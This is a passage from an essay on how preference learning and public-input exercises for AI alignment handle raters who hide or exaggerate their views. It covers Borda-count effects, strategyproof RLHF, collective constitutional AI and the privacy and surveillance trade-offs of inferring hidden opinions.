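Suppose that 20% of users have low incomes and gain 10 points each from the information, while the other 80% lose one point each from the distraction. Including the information gains users 1.2 points on average, but an answer that includes it loses 80% of the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, when every pair of answers is equally likely to come up, standard preference learning ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each answer by the average probability that it beats the others. The rule reflects how often people prefer an answer but not how much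 it matters to them. They also proved that even unlimited comparisons can't always show which answer is best on average.

Their remedy is to have the reward model predict a spread of scores for each answer instead of one score. They tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some raters judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless. When they trained one version of the model on helpfulness judgements alone, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores. With harmlessness judgements alone, it explained 77%. The figure fell to 53% when they mixed the two without labels, a sign that something unrecorded was affecting the ratings.

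The spread can also make a system more cautious. The researchers used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time. A model that rated each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted scores did so 13% of the time and was only slightly worse at rating helpfulness.

This method is better at signaling hidden views than at correcting for them. If only some raters feel watched, their choices may differ enough from the others' to widen the spread, but an honest disagreement about mines would widen it too. If every critic of the mine hides their view, the ratings look unanimous and there is no spread to detect. A developer could do better by recording whether each choice could be traced to the rater and giving the reward model that information. The model could then estimate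 how raters choose when nobody can identify them, provided that some of them did work anonymously.

### Exaggeration and fear need different remedies

Some raters misreport because they want to influence the system. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count can reward this. A rater who wants answer A to win can mark its closest rival as worse than answers she likes less.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study how much damage raters can do by misreporting their preferences. A learning method is strategyproof if no rater can get a result she prefers by misreporting, whatever the others do. They show that existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof, and that for one of them a single strategic rater can make the resulting system almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, the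 rater overstates her preference about a feature that nobody, including her, cares about.

Making a method fully strategyproof severely limits how it can choose. A theorem about voting implies that any such method must either always follow one rater or always choose between the same two options. In the worst case, a strategyproof method with 100 raters therefore achieves only 1% of the satisfaction the best system would. These are mathematical limits, and the paper doesn't measure how often real raters exaggerate.

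Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise method that estimates how much each rater values each feature of an answer, takes the median across raters, and picks the system that does best under a pessimistic reading of the result. Under certain assumptions, raters can gain little by lying, and the system approaches the best one as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow.

Using the median limits the effect of raters who exaggerate, but it doesn't correct for raters who hide their views out of fear. Suppose five raters score, from 0 to 10, how critical of the mine an answer should be.

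| What happens | Reports | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is sincere | 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 | 4.4 | 4 |
| The strongest critic exaggerates | 2, 3, 4, 6, 10 | 5.0 | 4 |
| The two strongest critics hide | 2, 3, 4, 2, 2 | 2.6 | 2 |

The exaggerator was already above the median, so she can't move it by going higher. The frightened critics lower it because they move from above it to below it.

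Raters who exaggerate and raters who are afraid also want different things. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that raters care only about how the finished system behaves. A frightened rater may lie even when she knows her answers will barely affect the system, because she cares about who reads them. A developer can deal with exaggeration by limiting the influence of extreme answers, and with fear by limiting who can see the answers.

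These remedies can conflict. The median method has to link all of a rater's choices to estimate what she values, which makes her easier to identify than if the developer shuffled every choice separately. Full anonymity also makes it harder to stop someone from voting twice. A developer might compromise by giving each rater one random identity that nobody can connect to her account and limiting how many comparisons she makes under it.

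The median can also fail a minority with a strong need. In the Pell Grant example, the median user would slightly prefer to leave the information out, so the poorer students would lose again. A rule that counted how strongly people feel would help them, but it would also let people regain influence by exaggerating.

### What public-input exercises asked and who could see the answers

Developers can also ask the public directly how AI should behave. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) aimed to train a model on principles that ordinary Americans had written. They recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, because the recruitment company's tools didn't allow it. They excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI.

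Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure" on statements that other participants had written, and could add their own after 30 votes. They produced 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, irrelevant suggestions and offensive remarks. Software then sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and scored each statement:

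score = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree)

The final principles came from statements that scored at least about 0.72. Multiplying the shares stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also makes the score sensitive to people hiding their views. A statement that 90% of both groups privately support should score 0.81. If 15% of its supporters in one group press "pass" because agreeing feels risky, the score drops to 0.69 and the statement misses the cutoff. Moderators could add to the problem by removing a sincere view that most people find offensive.

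The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's principles at the time, and the two were about equally capable. This shows that public input can change a model without making it less useful, but it doesn't show whether the input was candid.

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts and explained their choices. All of them could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of an AI system that applied the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. They differed most often on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

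People may be especially cautious about these subjects, so the real disagreement could be larger or smaller than the rankings suggest. OpenAI published the dataset for other researchers to use, which makes its work easier to check. But participants in a future exercise may write more guardedly if they expect their answers to be published. The company lists several limitations, including the small sample and how it chose the prompts, but does not list the possibility that participants held back their views.

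The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind, gave participants more privacy from each other. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in Britain (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Most came from an online recruitment platform, but the researchers also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the population.

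In the usual procedure, about five people each privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The system drafted statements that the whole group might accept and predicted how each member would rank them. The members then ranked the best drafts, wrote private criticisms of the winner and received a revised version. They saw the group statements but not each other's opinions. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

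The first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, the same as the minority's average share of the group. The weight rose to 0.36 after the criticisms. So the procedure can give dissenters more than proportional influence, but only if they tell the machine what they think. If two people in a group of five disagree with the rest and one of them hides it, the system starts with a minority of 20% instead of 40% and has one fewer critic to learn from.

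*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a follow-up article, argues that people may share their true feelings more readily because they don't face each other. It also acknowledges that the system assumes sincere input, and leaves open whether people would still take part in good faith if real political decisions depended on the result. Researchers could test whether privacy makes people more candid by telling a random half of participants, before they write, that the rest of the group will read their opinions.

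Privacy makes it harder for people to check how their contributions were used. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) argues that participants should be able to trace and contest how a system represents them, and that their approval of the final statement is not enough. A platform could show each person privately how it had used her opinion, but a public record of who said what would reveal that opinion to the people she was hiding it from.

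The people who stay away may also differ from those who take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a discussion if AI ran it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. A discussion run by AI about how AI should behave could therefore miss many critics of AI, even if everyone who takes part is candid.

### What people ask for in their own words

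In all these exercises, people reacted to particular questions, statements or answers. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyses what 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers wrote in the PRISM survey when asked to describe how an AI system should behave.

Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But people meant different things by it. Some wanted the AI to present all sides so they could decide for themselves, which is close to Overton pluralism. Others wanted sources that experts agree on, and some wanted the truth even if it was "unpopular". A few asked for answers that fitted their own outlook, such as their religion, and this would need a steerable model.

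They also disagreed about guardrails, the limits on what an AI system will say. About 11% mentioned them, and of those people, 65% wanted them, 23% rejected them and the rest had mixed feelings. Some objectors described the limits as censorship or defended speech that others consider hateful, so at least some people will write down a contentious opinion for a researcher, though the survey can't show how many others held back.

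People can also leave an opinion out of such answers without meaning to hide it. The responses averaged 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat them as whatever came to mind first. Only 2% of people asked for privacy, but many of the others might have wanted it if the survey had mentioned it. A developer therefore can't assume that everyone who left something out was hiding a view, or that none of them cared about it.

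Many people wanted the AI to behave one way by default and another way if the user asked. A developer could follow this by having the AI present a range of views by default and adopt a particular one on request. The teacher could then ask for the best case for closing the mine and get a useful answer even if no survey had counted her.

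## Should hidden preferences count at all?

Correcting for hidden views makes sense only if people's private preferences are a better guide to what they want than their public ones. A private preference is by definition free of social pressure, but it may still be ill-informed, unkind or fleeting. If someone hides an opinion because he is ashamed of it, an AI system does not help him by acting on it.

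### When people have good reasons to hold back

Suppose one of the teacher's colleagues wants the mine closed because he resents the miners for earning more than he does. He says nothing at the staff meeting because he thinks resentment is a bad reason to put people out of work. An anonymous survey would count both him and the teacher as hidden opponents of the mine.

In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, the political philosopher Goodin argues for "laundering" some preferences, which means leaving them out when adding up what people want. As a utilitarian, he looks for reasons to do this within people's own preferences. People have preferences about their preferences, so if the colleague wishes he didn't feel resentment, ignoring that resentment respects what he wants. People might also agree to give up their wishes to meddle in others' lives if everyone else did the same. And a driver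 who refuses to wear a seat belt may have plans that depend on staying healthy, so his own deeper preferences count against his choice.

Goodin takes another reason from the economist John Harsanyi, who argues in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* for counting only a person's "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a good state of mind to choose. Even then he would exclude "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice", because the goodwill that obliges us to help people can't oblige us to help them hurt someone else. By this standard, the colleague's resentment wouldn't count even if he were proud of it. A confidential survey doesn't measure true preferences in this sense, since people can be angry or misinformed in private.

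People may also want different things as citizens than as individuals. Goodin cites anthropologists who found that Thai villagers often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, as community values became more important during the discussions. He thinks people have several sets of preferences and leave the selfish ones out of collective decisions. But pressure from neighbours could also have changed the votes.

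Some views form only in discussion. Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, describes a theory associated with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in which people in public debate can't defend a policy just by saying it benefits them. They have to appeal to the common good, and over time they come to care about it. Elster is largely sympathetic but warns against attributing this change to people's discomfort at saying things they don't believe. Preferences adopted to relieve that discomfort are not autonomous, meaning they don't really come from the person.

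Even a confidential survey may create a view instead of uncovering one. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form their preferences when asked about them. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the odds are the same.

### When private preferences adapt to circumstances

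In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster's essay *Sour grapes* uses the story to explain adaptive preferences, which people form without noticing because they can't have something else. A miner's daughter who sees no way to earn a living in the town except through the mine might stop wanting a cleaner river. She would then sincerely support the mine, even in a confidential survey.

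Elster offers two ways to recognise such preferences. The first is to see whether they reverse. Suppose the daughter starts to want the mine closed when another employer opens in the town, then supports the mine again when that employer leaves. Her preference depends on her circumstances. If she had changed her mind because she learned something about the river, she probably wouldn't have changed it back. The second way is to ask whether she knows she could do something else. If she does and still wants to work at the mine, a lack of alternatives can't explain her preference, although some other irrational cause might.

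According to *Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein holds that a democracy may override some preferences, including those that have adapted to unjust conditions. An AI developer would be presumptuous to do the same and decide that the daughter doesn't want what she says she wants. A more modest step would be to record people's answers together with the alternatives they had.

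### Why fear is different

Fear still isn't a form of reflection. The teacher has worked out what the parents would do if they heard her view of the mine, but she hasn't reconsidered the view itself.

In *Self-Censorship for Democrats*, Festenstein (2018) reserves the political sense of "self-censorship" for cases where someone's power or influence explains why a person withholds something we would expect them to say. Ordinary tact and a negotiator's caution don't qualify unless power explains them too.

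One way to apply this is to ask whether the person would still hold back if the threat disappeared. The resentful colleague would, but the teacher wouldn't. A confidential survey could ask people what they think and then whether they want an AI system to take their answer into account, which would let the colleague withdraw his opinion. This idea is untested, and some people would no doubt want the system to act on their resentment.

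A system that treats silence caused by fear as consent also rewards whoever caused the fear. If a chatbot takes the town's forum at face value, a mine owner who frightens 20 of the 40 opponents into silence gains 15 percentage points of apparent support in the chatbot's answers.

The people with the most to lose may be the first to censor themselves, but the higher rate of self-censorship among educated Americans suggests that the weakest people don't always self-censor the most.

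Kuran argues that hiding preferences also harms society as a whole. As Econlib notes, policymakers may rely on expressed opinion, so a false consensus can sustain a policy that few people want. Kuran uses preference falsification to help explain both the long survival of communism and its sudden collapse. The New Republic's review of his book quotes a Hungarian who said a year after the revolution, "Today, you can't find a Communist anywhere." Many people had probably been pretending to support the party, but some sincere communists may have started hiding their views once it lost power.

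### Hidden contempt and hidden faith

Suppose a man hides his contempt for a religious minority because his employer would fire him for it, and a woman from that minority hides her faith because her neighbours would shun her. Many people would want an AI system to give weight to her preference but not to his. A rule that separates the two without judging what they believe would be convenient.

| Possible test | His contempt | Her faith |
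|---|---|---|
| Does someone else's power explain the silence? | Yes, his employer's | Yes, her neighbours' |
| Did the person form the view freely? | Possibly | Possibly |
| Is it about how other people should live or be treated? | Yes | No, if she only wants to worship |
| Would the person give up meddling in others' lives if everyone did? | Perhaps not, if he never expects to need protection | Probably |

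The first two tests fail because they concern what caused a view or a silence. Elster treats the origin of a preference as separate from its moral content, and sees no way to rule out spite that is entirely a person's own.

The third test discards what the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called external preferences, which are preferences about what happens to other people. It separates this man from this woman, but it would also discard a third person's wish that the minority be treated well. The man could get around it by saying he only wants to choose his own neighbours. Chang (2000) gives such cases their own category in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, personal preferences based on external ones.

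The last test, Goodin's idea of mutual restraint, comes closest to a neutral rule. Its weakness is that members of a secure majority may be sure they will never need the minority's restraint in return. Goodin accepts that in that case only moral principle can explain why they would agree to protect the minority.

A rule can therefore sort many of the preferences, but somebody still has to judge that contempt deserves less weight than goodwill. Harsanyi acknowledged that an earlier philosopher who wanted to count only "legitimate" interests had given no clear formal criterion for them, and left the problem open. The judgement is also open to abuse. Elster raises the objection that power-seeking people would take over any institution for filtering out bad preferences. A developer who excludes some views should at least publish the list and keep it short.

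### Measuring a view without giving it authority

A developer can measure a view without letting it influence how a system behaves. Goodin wants official decisions to disregard ugly preferences, but he doesn't want to stop people from holding or voicing them. Parliamentary rules similarly keep certain remarks out of debates but let members make them elsewhere.

A chatbot could therefore tell a user that an estimated 15% of a town feels contempt for a minority without making 15% of its own answers contemptuous. Members of the minority might need to know that figure. The teacher's opposition to the mine could have more influence than that contempt, because a developer might use it both to report local opinion and to choose a default answer about the mine.

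Publishing an estimate of hidden preferences can still do harm, even if the estimate is accurate. If people who hold a group in contempt learn that many others agree with them, more of them may speak up, by the same process that can set off a revolution. Members of that group might then censor themselves. Festenstein argues that democracies should sometimes tolerate self-censorship, partly because unrestrained speech can damage other citizens' ability to take part.

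### Norms instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences should not be the target of alignment. It proposes aligning each AI system with standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated. For example, a driverless car would follow the rules of the road, and an assistant would meet an agreed ideal of good assistance.

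Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat what people tell developers as evidence about such standards. They imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted stories. This shows what users would enjoy, but it doesn't settle whether the chatbot should do it, and copyright holders might deserve a veto. They also point out that raters already tend to judge answers against standards such as helpfulness, rather than say what they personally want.

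This approach could work better when some people stay silent. If half the mine's opponents keep quiet, a developer's count of them will be wrong, but the other half can still explain their reasons, and only one person needs to raise the problem of the river for everyone.

But fear can distort a negotiation too. Festenstein cites critics who see public deliberation as a "gentleman's club", whose norms of speech lead marginalised groups to suppress their own interests. If everyone who objects to the mine is afraid of its owner, nobody will mention the river, and the owner can say the whole town agreed. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, adds that participation puts the burden on communities to work out and communicate their values, so those with less support may end up with worse-aligned systems.

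Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a partial answer, because they don't treat every agreement as fair. One account they discuss requires that everyone gain relative to a fair starting position. A more demanding one requires that developers be able to justify the standards to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. An agreement reached under threat would meet neither requirement.

If people can't reach an agreement, one proposal is to use norms that they would hypothetically accept. But someone then has to predict what people would object to, and a prediction based on public text will miss the objections that people were afraid to write down. A developer who relies on norms therefore still needs confidential evidence, mainly to discover objections rather than to count supporters.

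### When looking for hidden views becomes surveillance

A developer might try to infer what particular people are hiding, perhaps from the subjects they avoid. Suppose 5% of 10,000 people secretly oppose a government, and a tool identifies 90% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It flags 450 real opponents and 950 other people, so about two-thirds of the people it flags are wrongly accused. They can't easily clear their names, because a real opponent would also deny the accusation.

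A more accurate tool could make the record worse. The teacher can now protect herself by saying nothing about the mine. If her employer's software treats silence as a sign of opposition, she will have to praise the mine to be safe. The record would then contain false praise, which is much harder to detect and correct than silence.

Governments and companies could also misuse the methods for correcting a model. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) argues that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censorship and manipulation, because the techniques that stop a model from explaining how to make a bomb can also stop it from discussing history. It cites a report that China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse. About half concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

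Ball and Hackemann don't discuss inferring hidden views, but their argument applies to it. A developer who can double the weight given to hidden critics' choices can also halve it. Knowing which subjects people hide their views on would help a developer correct a model, but it would also help a government look for dissent. Ball and Hackemann recommend independent audits, competition between models and public education, and they oppose halting alignment research. They acknowledge the objection that governments have other ways to censor AI, such as banning foreign models.

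Three safeguards would reduce the danger to the people whose views a developer studies. The first is to estimate hidden views only for groups. To correct a model, a developer needs to know how many people hide a view, not who they are. If raters' own devices mask their answers before sending them, the developer never receives the real ones. But this doesn't protect the group, because a government that learns that 40% of a town secretly opposes it can punish the whole town.

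Deleting the original answers protects people from hackers, courts and whoever later buys the company. But people have to trust that the deletion happened, and deletion doesn't remove what a model has already learned. It can also expose someone. Suppose a developer reports that four of a school's ten staff oppose a mine, then deletes one teacher's answer at her request and changes the figure to three of nine. Anyone who sees both figures and knows that she withdrew can work out that she opposed the mine. Reporting figures only for large groups, and adding some random error to them, would make this much harder.

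Consent is the weakest protection against exposure, because a rater who needs the work may not feel free to refuse, and refusing can look like having something to hide. But it is the only one of the three protections that lets people decide whether their private views should count. The teacher might be glad to have her opposition included in an anonymous total, while her resentful colleague might prefer to leave his own views out.
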